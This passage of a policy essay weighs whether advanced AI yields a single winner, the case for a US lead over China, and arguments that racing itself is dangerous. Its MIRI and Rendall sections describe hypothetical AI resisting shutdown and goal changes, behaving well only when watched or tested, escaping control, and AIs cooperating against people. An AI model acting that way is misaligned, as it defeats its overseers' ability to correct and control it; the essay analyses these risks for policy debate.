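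Weaker systems might be much less useful than Christiano expects. An AI that can do nine-tenths of a scientist's work may still have to wait for the scientist to do the rest. Businesses and regulators also take time to adapt, and superintelligence could arrive before they do if it is only a few years away. Christiano's prediction about growth would then fail even if AI had improved smoothly. Rivals could still have systems nearly as good as the leader's, but the world would have had little practice using such systems to defend itself.

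In his comments on Bostrom's chapter, Christiano agreed that a very fast change in capabilities would probably produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He argued that a billion-dollar project that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and that governments would be more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than to let it steal everyone else's.

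He did worry about a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research capacity suddenly went from a small part of the economy to most of the resources that matter, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. If the change were slow, others would have time to acquire research capacity too.

### One level ahead, or fifteen

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that rival systems could coexist because a decisive advantage may depend on how far ahead the leader is. People who expect a single winner seem to imagine some level of capability N at which an AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, even those at level N−1. But an AI at level 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15 and not those at level 29. Similarly, a modern air force could easily destroy one from 1940, but nobody would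 expect it to easily destroy one whose equipment was two years older than its own.

On this view, reaching a given level of capability first gives little advantage unless the others are far behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a leader could easily get that far ahead. Adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Followers can copy or steal from the leader, and a country that expects to lose may resort to sabotage or even missile strikes.

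But the leader's lead in levels depends on speed, as it did for Bostrom's cyclists. It equals the lag divided by the time each level takes. If each level takes four months and the follower is four months behind, the leader is one level ahead. If AI research accelerates until the leader gains a level every week, the same four-month lag amounts to about seventeen levels, which is more than the distance between 15 and 30. The argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks being first is enough, but a much weaker one to Bostrom, whose leader wins because a large gap opens within a few months.

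A single step could also be very large, as Yudkowsky thinks the step from chimpanzees to humans was. And a small step in AI might cross an important threshold in another field. Suppose one AI system can locate nine of a rival's ten nuclear submarines and a slightly better one can locate all ten. Only the second might make a first strike tempting.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the objection that an intelligence explosion would quickly open a large gap between the leader and its rivals. They reply that an agent has a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of the leading systems, and that rapid, careless progress makes loss of control more likely. This gives a government reason not to count on winning, but it doesn't show that several systems would coexist, because an AI that escaped control might rule alone.

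### Doubts about an explosion

The case for coexistence would be much stronger without an intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer readers to a 2024 paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

Thorstad argues that this would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that there are several reasons to expect it to slow down. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. By 2014, maintaining the pace of progress in computer chips took about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even an AI that wrote perfect code would still have to wait for experiments and new hardware. Chips also have physical limits. And more computing power may bring only modest gains in ability.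 In chess and weather forecasting, steady improvement has required exponential growth in computing power.

The best reply is that AI would itself do the research that improves AI. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability takes one and a half times as much research as the last, but also makes research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If each took three times as much research, it would take one and a half times as long as the one before, and there would be no explosion. So diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms might avoid the diminishing returns to computing power and data, though gains from algorithms could diminish as well.

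This reply is weaker against the point about bottlenecks, because a laboratory can copy its AI researchers far more easily than it can copy a chip factory. But even if Thorstad is right, there could still be a single winner, because two years of acceleration might put one project too far ahead to catch while falling far short of what the singularity hypothesis predicts. An intelligence explosion would not guarantee a single winner either, since, as Hanson suggested, the whole industry might take off together.

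### Rivals can be dangerous too

Many people find a balance of power more reassuring than a singleton, but it could still end in disaster.

One danger is war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country may attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it. Even a mistaken fear could cause a war, so two countries might destroy each other over an advantage that neither could have had. AIs acting for themselves could face the same problem, as in Sotala's example of two systems that each have reason to strike early.

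Another danger is that the AIs might cooperate against people. Yudkowsky said it was much easier to argue that AIs would keep up with one another than that humans would keep up with them. He argued that if the AIs didn't value human life, they would all gain by agreeing to cut out slow, defenseless people who contributed nothing. Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and could not easily exterminate people without threatening those institutions. History gives Hanson's argument only limited support, since European settlers in the Americas respected one another's property while taking land from the people who already lived there.

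People could also lose power without any AI disobeying them. Suppose one bank has a person approve every loan and its competitor lets an AI decide in a second. The first bank may have to do the same or go out of business. If this happened in armies and governments too, people could gradually give up control even though each decision to do so made sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the catastrophic risks of AI that alignment alone would not prevent. Having many developers makes this loss of control harder to stop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a RAND analysis warning that if nobody can suppress rival AI programs, some may continue dangerous work even when others hold back.

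More time would help with some of these problems. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is probably more likely to end well than a fast one, but is not clearly safer in every respect, because weaker AI would have disrupted the economy and society before the most dangerous systems arrived.

Hanson does not expect people to remain in charge forever. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* reports that Hanson predicts artificial life will eventually conquer the Earth, and that the planet's rulers will probably not be very similar to us. In Info-Tech's interview *Robin Hanson*, he suggests thinking of AIs as our descendants and expects competition among them to continue. Even if many AIs coexist, this view offers little comfort to someone who cares mainly about humans keeping control.

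### How several powers could become one

A balance among the first advanced systems might not last. One power could conquer the others after a later breakthrough, since rivals who are evenly matched at one level of capability may not be at a higher one. Deterrence could also weaken if it relied on countries threatening to attack one another's large data centers, because better algorithms and hardware might eventually make those data centers unnecessary, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out.

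The powers could also merge. Hanson suggested that developers who feared being left behind could exchange shares in their projects. If they exchanged enough, they would own the same projects and have less reason to compete. AIs might be able to merge more completely than companies do. Two systems could design a successor that pursued a compromise between their goals, check that it did so, and hand over to it everything they controlled.

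A treaty is the most peaceful route. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want countries to agree on rules for developing AGI safely and perhaps to enforce them globally. They think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond even to small violations. A body that could impose its rules on every state, rather than only inspect data centers, would be a singleton even if its members had created it to keep any one of them from ruling.

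One reason to expect a singleton eventually is that a balance of power can collapse in any decade, whereas a singleton can prevent challenges to itself. If the chance of a collapse into a singleton were only 5 percent per decade, the chance of one within two centuries would be about 64 percent. So Bostrom could be right that a singleton will eventually form, even if the first superintelligence is very unlikely to take over. But if a singleton formed that late, there would be little reason to expect the builder of the first advanced AI to control it.

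## The case that the leading country decides the outcome

People who think the leading country decides the outcome expect AI to become the main source of military and economic power within years. They think whichever country is ahead then could determine how much of the world lives under free governments for a century or longer. Not all of them expect one state to rule everyone.

One could make this case for any country, but its best-known defenders are American. They want the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China, specifically its ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

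### Aschenbrenner's three claims

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He begins with military power, arguing that superintelligence would amount to billions of scientists and engineers, each better than the best humans, and could take a country through decades of military progress in a few years. His example of such a lead is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

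Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if takeoff is fast. He expects such a lead to be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. The Gulf War is not evidence for this part of the argument, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition also left Saddam Hussein in power, so even such a one-sided victory did not give it control of Iraq.

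Aschenbrenner's second claim is that a dictatorship with superintelligence could last forever. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police officers, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Robots replacing them would do neither, and AI could check every citizen for signs of disloyalty. Aschenbrenner supports democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can find and correct its mistakes. He does not argue that American values are the correct ones.

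The third claim is that a large lead would make the technology safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check its systems and still be eighteen months ahead, while a country two months ahead would lose its lead. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could provide the same time for safety checks. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that secretly broke a treaty could gain a decisive advantage. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and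 on the spread of dangerous technology.

Aschenbrenner's first claim creates a problem for this deal. If the United States were as powerful as he expects, nothing would force it to keep its promise, and China's leaders would know that.

A lead over China also doesn't by itself allow any American company to slow down. If three companies are a few months apart, the first to stop for six months will fall behind the other two, unless the government makes all three stop at the same time. The lead also has to be protected from theft. Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building power plants and data centers faster than America and stealing the best algorithms, or even finished models. He therefore wanted American laboratories to tighten their security immediately.

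### Anthropic's version

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar argument with more attention to repression. Amodei asks what would happen if one country's military controlled a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The state might have an unbeatable army of drones, read and understand all the world's electronic communications, shape people's opinions through AI companions that had known them for years, and take strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". He fears that recursive self-improvement could make the leader very hard to catch, and wants to make sure the leader isn't an authoritarian state.

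Amodei worries most about the CCP, because it combines advanced AI with autocratic government and a surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, undemocratic countries that host large data centers third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

Amodei's argument, unlike Aschenbrenner's, does not depend on anyone conquering the world, so showing that rival systems would coexist does not refute it. Several powers might hold one another in check, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while each used AI to repress its own people permanently.

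But this also limits what an American lead could achieve, since China might be able to run an automated police state with AI two years behind the best. To prevent that, democracies would have to do more than stay ahead. Amodei hopes a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI, and he supports helping democratic intelligence services weaken autocracies from the inside. Aschenbrenner would promise China noninterference, but a Chinese official who read both essays would have good reason to doubt that promise.

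To address competition among American companies, Amodei would first deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would give democracies a few years that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Regulation and industry standards would then restrain competition among their companies. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed a coalition whose members would share chips with one another, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. He also suggested that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

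Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the first, the American government has stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centers, and made it harder to copy American models by distillation (training one model on another's answers). American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match the best models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI and strengthen their cyberdefenses, and their lead gives them more influence over China on safety.

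In the second future, the government has done none of this and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap, adequate AI to much of the world. American models are still slightly better, but that no longer gives democracies a security advantage.

The contrast between the two futures makes a good case that the size of a lead can matter. It is a weaker guide to what a large lead would bring, because Anthropic assumes that the leading country would use its lead well, and the first future includes no serious accident with an American system, no abuse of AI by an American government and no Chinese attempt to sabotage the data centers.

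### Companies with something to gain

Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. Chip restrictions hold back its Chinese competitors, laws against distillation would protect its models, and government help with exports would bring it customers. The Decoder reported in January that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with the data company Palantir. Anthropic's *2028* suggests that Chinese officials who call export controls futile are probably trying to influence American policy, and readers can fairly apply the same suspicion to Anthropic.

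Commercial interests don't all favor the same policy, however. Export restrictions reduce chip makers' sales, and some of Amodei's proposals would cost Anthropic money or limit its freedom. He wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's, and says the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny. So Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims about chips and Chinese laboratories against other evidence, but it doesn't show that those claims are false. It also has no bearing on whether a permanent dictatorship is possible.

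### Winning the race as American policy

The American government has adopted the language of a race more fully than Anthropic has. The Trump administration wrote in its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 that the country was in a race for "global dominance" and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in a statement that America must win to remain the leading economic and military power, and that it must avoid "Orwellian uses of AI".

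This goal has support in both parties. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) described a June hearing at which both Republicans and Democrats wanted to keep the lead. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk of AI, and Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race" (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). In September, a day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump said winning would help deal with the technology's risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some safety measures but told reporters that losing the country's edge over China would threaten national security (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

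These officials and Aschenbrenner don't always mean the same thing by a lead. The Action Plan emphasizes the spread of American chips, models and applications. But a country could supply most of the world's AI without having a military system that could disarm its rivals, or the reverse. Anthropic distinguishes four kinds of competition: developing the most capable models, adopting them at home, distributing them abroad, and staying politically stable while the economy changes. It considers the first most important, but thinks a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by using them better.

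Selling chips widely looks sensible if the goal is to have the most customers, but selling them to a rival looks foolish if the goal is to have the most capable AI. Amodei compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

Even allies may not welcome American dominance. The Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) commented on the plan in *Noteworthy* (2025), where Vivek Chilukuri points out that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies. Calling publicly for dominance makes it harder to persuade them to build on American technology.

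People who want a lead also disagree about how long it has to last. In Aschenbrenner's argument, it has to last only until the United States has an advantage that nobody could reverse. Anthropic thinks the word "race" is misleading, because there may be no finish line after which one side has won for good. If Anthropic is right, the United States would have to renew its lead with every generation of models, and time spent on safety could shrink that lead each time. A government should take much smaller risks to have better models for eighteen months than it might reasonably take to protect freedom for a century.

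### Security, values and safety

People who want America to lead often treat military security, political values and care over safety as a single reason, but each can apply without the others. Suppose China became a democracy but remained a military rival. The danger of a permanent dictatorship would shrink, but American generals would still not want China to have weapons they couldn't counter. Now suppose France took the lead. Few Americans would fear an invasion or the loss of their political freedom, but a careless French laboratory could still lose control of its AI. And if the United States were two years ahead but its companies used the time only to build faster, the lead might protect it from China without making it any less likely to lose control of its own AI.

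The argument that a lead allows more care over safety depends least on which country leads. A two-year lead would give Chinese developers as much time as it would give American ones. Someone who prefers an American lead for this reason must think either that American developers would use the time better or that a Chinese lead would be smaller.

An American lead and a Chinese lead each have advantages for safety. Most research on misalignment has come from Western countries, and Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. A Chinese lead would also probably be narrow, because China would first have to overtake the United States, which is ahead now, and both countries might rush. But the Chinese government could reduce competition inside China by merging its laboratories or ordering them all to slow down, and it is uncertain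 whether American companies would give up part of a lead.

### A future led by the Chinese Communist Party

The CCP's record gives plenty of reason for concern. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where the security services have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring on a scale that human officers could not have managed alone. But we can't tell from this what the party would do if it had superintelligence and no serious rivals.

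People's daily lives might be better than the record suggests. Governments often repress critics because they fear losing power, and a party that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to care what people said. Superintelligence might help its planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, in which tens of millions starved. A party that is at least nominally communist might even share the wealth from AI more widely than a few American companies would.

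Most of these hopes are weak. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because it was secure. People whose labor was no longer needed and who could not vote would have little influence over how the state treated them, so their share of the wealth would depend on their rulers' goodwill.

Even a comfortable future under the party could lose most of the good that was possible. Many societies once accepted slavery and excluded women from public life, and they changed partly because people could argue against the official view. Present societies are probably making moral mistakes too, perhaps in how they treat animals or will treat digital minds. A government that decided what counted as true could preserve such mistakes for as long as it ruled, which would matter most if it could never fall. Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument for democracy.

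This argument is about forms of government and doesn't depend on Chinese culture being worse than American culture. Taiwan shares much of its cultural heritage with the mainland but has free elections and a lively press, and in 2019 it became the first place in Asia to legalize same-sex marriage. North and South Korea show even more clearly how differently people with a common culture can live under different governments. If the argument is right, a democratic China would be a much better leader than an authoritarian United States.

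The party might also change. Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, its leaders moved from collective farming toward a market economy. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence could remove the pressures that have made governments change. That is possible, but AI would also transform China's economy and society, and nobody knows what the party's leaders would want after that.

Critics of Amodei also object that repression at home doesn't make a country dangerous to others. Amodei himself says the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the CCP's AI. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Defenders of an American lead can point to China's threats against Taiwan and its export of surveillance technology. They can also argue that it would be reckless to rely on the good intentions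 of any government with overwhelming power, but I see no way to limit that argument to China.

 

### The United States that the argument assumes

An American lead protects freedom only if America remains free. Aschenbrenner admits that anyone with superintelligence would be terribly tempted to crush opposition, and hopes that the American constitutional tradition would prevent this. Amodei, who is more worried, writes that safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, and that AI could bypass those that remain because it takes so few people to operate. Some soldiers today might refuse a president's illegal order to attack protesters, but an obedient drone army would carry it out.

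Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would forbid mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. In his June essay he also proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, perhaps giving courts an "off switch" for those used abroad, and stopping agencies from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance.

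These proposals would help, but the United States could easily take the lead without adopting them. A government can restrict chip exports by order, but many of the safeguards need legislation. AsiaOne notes that Congress has repeatedly failed to pass even narrow regulation of the technology industry. Anthropic lists political stability among its four kinds of competition but says little more about it.

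The best reply is that the American system should be compared with China's, not with a perfect democracy. American presidents face elections, independent courts and a two-term limit, while China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018. This is a strong reason to trust the American system more today. But if the advantage could be permanent, these safeguards would also have to restrain every later government that inherited it.

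### China's stated position and the fear of American dominance

China's government also wants to lead. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set the goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. But China's leaders now speak mostly about cooperation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, possibly based in Shanghai, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). President Xi Jinping called for international cooperation again in November, before a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, according to Noovo Info's *Le président chinois appelle à «renforcer la coopération» internationale sur l’IA* (2026).

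Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) summarizes a fuller account that Xi gave in Shanghai in July. He encouraged open-source development and said that AI must always remain under human control. He wanted AI to respect differences between civilizations, and he wanted the United Nations to have an important role in governing it and poorer countries to get help developing it. He also opposed stretching the idea of national security too far and putting one country's security above that of others, which sounds like a criticism of American export controls.

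These principles suit China's interests. China cannot buy the best chips, so it gains from openness, and Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, presents Xi's diplomacy as a challenge to American dominance. The principles also would not rule out what Amodei fears. An AI that identified dissidents for the police would be under human control, and a government could defend its use as part of its own civilization. China's offer of cooperation may still be sincere, because China has as much reason as anyone to fear a system that nobody controls.

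China also has reason to fear an American victory. Asia Times described the Action Plan as a vision of a world controlled by all-knowing American technology. A Chinese strategist could go further and reuse Aschenbrenner's military argument with the countries reversed. The American government openly seeks dominance in AI, and Aschenbrenner predicts that a lead of a couple of years would let it destroy a rival's military power without taking significant casualties. On that view, China must not let the United States build advanced AI first.

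Americans can answer that their political system is better, and there are good arguments that it is, but those arguments are about values rather than military security. Both governments have the same security reason to want the lead, so that reason doesn't help people in India or Brazil decide which government they want to have it.

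## The case that racing is the danger, whoever wins

If the United States and China each fear what the other would do with a lead, both have reason to hurry. Some critics think racing is more dangerous than a win by either country, though for different reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that does what its makers want. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) take no position on how likely that failure is, but argue that the usual case for racing defeats itself. Rendall and colleagues, who write about international relations, think an AI race adds a new danger to two that arms races have always had. Someone could reject any one of these arguments and still accept the others.

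### Why the builder's flag might not matter

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. *The Problem*, which MIRI published the same year, sets out similar reasoning step by step.

The argument begins with the claim that AI won't stay at human level for long. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. Developers can also increase an AI's computing power tenfold far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain.

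The next claim is that a superintelligence will behave as if it has goals, because long and difficult projects require persistence. The chess program Stockfish finds another plan whenever an opponent blocks one. An AI that handled real obstacles as well as Stockfish handles those on a chessboard would also find ways around people who tried to shut it down or change its goals.

The argument then depends on developers being unable to choose those goals. They adjust a modern AI until it behaves well rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior. Evolution, for example, favored people who ate nutritious food, but it left them with a taste for sugar and fat, which now leads them to junk food. Tests may not reveal such a mismatch, since a system might behave well only because it has no chance of taking over. The first real test would come when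 the system could take over, and if it failed that test, there might be nobody left to try again.

The last step in the argument is that an AI with the wrong goals would be deadly even if it had nothing against people. More energy and materials would help it achieve almost any goal, and people could get in its way by building a second superintelligence with different goals.

None of these steps depends on the developer's country. MIRI compares superintelligence to a "global suicide bomb" that kills its developer along with everyone else, and expects the same result whether a liberal democracy or a dictatorship builds it. The book's online supplement, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, says an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest". Good intentions would not help much either. Chernobyl's operators neglected the safety manual for a reactor that physicists understood,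 and AI developers have no such manual.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They want a worldwide halt, and think alignment research could take several generations. Many other people who worry about AI are less certain. Katja Grace reported in TIME in 2023 that nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. A sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* would add "probably" to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare's reviewer thinks the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

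The claim that it makes no difference which country builds the system holds only if disaster is nearly as likely as MIRI believes. If the chance of disaster is 95 percent whoever builds it, the builder's country can matter in only one case out of twenty, but if the chance is 20 percent, it can matter in four out of five.

The case against racing needs much less confidence. Suppose two countries have a 50 percent chance of avoiding disaster if they take their time, and each is equally likely to end up leading. One of them could guarantee its lead by racing, but the hurry would cut the chance of avoiding disaster to 25 percent. That country would have a 25 percent chance of leading a surviving world either way. Racing would only replace the 25 percent chance that its rival leads a surviving world with an additional 25 percent chance that everyone dies.

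### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two assumptions behind such a project are also the best reasons to avoid it. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and the other is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and draw three conclusions.

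First, racing could start a war. A decisive advantage over China would have to include a way to stop China from retaliating with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who understood this would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They would have to act before the system was ready, because afterward it would be too late. A cyberattack or a limited strike on data centers might look less dangerous to them than waiting, especially if they thought the fighting wouldn't escalate. In one war game about a race to very advanced AI, the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, although they didn't face the real consequences of war.

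Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this:

- China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then China would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat.
- The United States might hide the project. But it would have to conceal enormous data centers, their electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

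Spying doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal the research, America's lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

The answer about an unaware China is the weakest of these. The United States might race because it expects China to understand the stakes in three years and wants to finish before then. Katzke and Futerman would have to show that China would notice in time, and a very sudden jump in capabilities might leave China no time to act.

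The argument about war holds even if the American system behaves well. A perfectly obedient superintelligence might even alarm rivals more, because it would reliably carry out American orders. If Chinese laboratories were six months ahead and had stopped publishing, and Beijing refused to discuss limits, some officials in Washington would propose an ultimatum or an attack. They would not feel much safer if they learned that Chinese researchers had solved alignment. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and two co-authors made a similar point in a policy paper. According to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, they objected that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". An attack on a rival's data centers might fail, but it could still start a war.

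The second conclusion is that the decisive advantage makes loss of control both worse and more likely. It is worse because a system that could defeat the Chinese military could presumably defeat the American one too. It is more likely because the system would also have to outperform every rival AI, which Katzke and Futerman think requires very fast progress. That would leave little time to check whether safety methods that worked on weaker systems still worked. Katzke and Futerman admit that a country could pull ahead gradually instead, but they expect rivals to copy it or intervene first. The claim about severity therefore follows almost directly from assuming a decisive advantage, but the claim about likelihood also depends on a forecast of how fast AI will advance and how quickly rivals will catch up.

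The third conclusion is that winning could destroy the democracy the project was supposed to defend. If a system gives its owner an advantage over every foreign army, the few people who control it also have an advantage over Congress, the courts and the police. The system would therefore need to refuse illegal orders, and somebody would have to decide which orders were illegal. A government could require several officials from different branches to approve any major use of the system. But a hurried, secret project is poorly suited to designing such a safeguard, and the people in charge might not want one.

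*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, describes the three dangers as barriers a state must pass in turn. Even a state with an 80 percent chance of passing each barrier would have only about a 50 percent chance of passing all three.

This argument is a reply to people who expect a decisive advantage, such as Aschenbrenner. It has less force against someone who wants a modest American lead for economic reasons, or who mainly fears what China would do to its own citizens. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general technological lead, which they don't oppose.

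### Two old dangers and a new one

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country which races to build superintelligence could be overtaken, start a war or lose control of its AI. Their case doesn't depend on superintelligence bringing a decisive advantage, because governments could do great harm just by fearing that it might.

A country that races to build superintelligence might create the competitor that beats it. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The American government has even let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If American leaders keep describing AI development as a race, China may decide that it has to compete.

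War could also start in ways other than a deliberate attack on data centers. Officials can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't easily measure how good a rival's AI is, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Hidden cyberattacks could make their estimates worse. A state that was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

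Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that fear of superintelligence would lead to preventive war. Political leaders may dismiss the technology as science fiction, and few would attack a nuclear-armed country over something that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion might frighten a government at least as much. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy won't bomb a rival to prevent it, but won't take precautions at home either.

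The danger they call new is losing control of the AI. Scholars of international relations usually describe the world as anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states, and an escaped superintelligence could become that authority. Scholars of AI and war have mostly considered narrower systems that could not do this.

The fear that a country's own weapon might end humanity is at least as old as nuclear weapons. Before the first atomic test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. One of them, Arthur Compton, said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance. But the physicists could calculate the danger before the test, and the bomb had no goals of its own. An AI might behave differently because it expected a test, or resist correction afterward.

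Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may decide what happens to everyone. If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 41 percent. A 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though only a few could afford to compete at the frontier today.

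### When the winner may also die

An ordinary arms race traps both sides because each does better by building weapons, whatever the other does. Grace argued in TIME that AI is different because the AI itself may win the race. The essay compares humanity to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach it by walking carefully, but one person sprints because someone clumsier might sprint first.

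Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, describes a simple game. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. If both build, neither takes anything. Grace then adds a chance that if either player builds, it destroys everything both of them have.

| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Neither builds | Only one builds | Both build |
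|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 each | Builder 9, other −10 | −1 each |
| 50% | 0 each | Builder −1, other −10 | −6 each |
| 100% | 0 each | Builder −11, other −10 | −11 each |

If there is no chance of destruction, the game is an arms race, and each player should build regardless of what the other does. If destruction is certain, neither should ever build. If the chance is 50 percent, each player does best by copying the other. When the rival refrains, a player gets 0 by refraining and −1 by building. When the rival builds, the player gets −10 by refraining and −6 by building.

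The same numbers determine how high the chance of destruction, *p*, must be before the best choice changes. A lone builder can expect 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 45 percent. Against a rival who builds, building is still the better choice until *p* reaches 90 percent.

Grace invented these payoffs, so the 45 percent is only an illustration. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a more general rule. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should prefer mutual restraint to building alone once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a country that builds alone cannot lose to its rival.

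But fear of losing still matters when neither side trusts the other. In the middle range, "both build" is as stable as "neither builds", although both players like it less. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and give an example in which a sensible government would still race. Suppose American leaders think they have a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will accept a 10 percent risk of extinction to avoid a 20 percent risk of Chinese dominance. They would choose not to build if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent.

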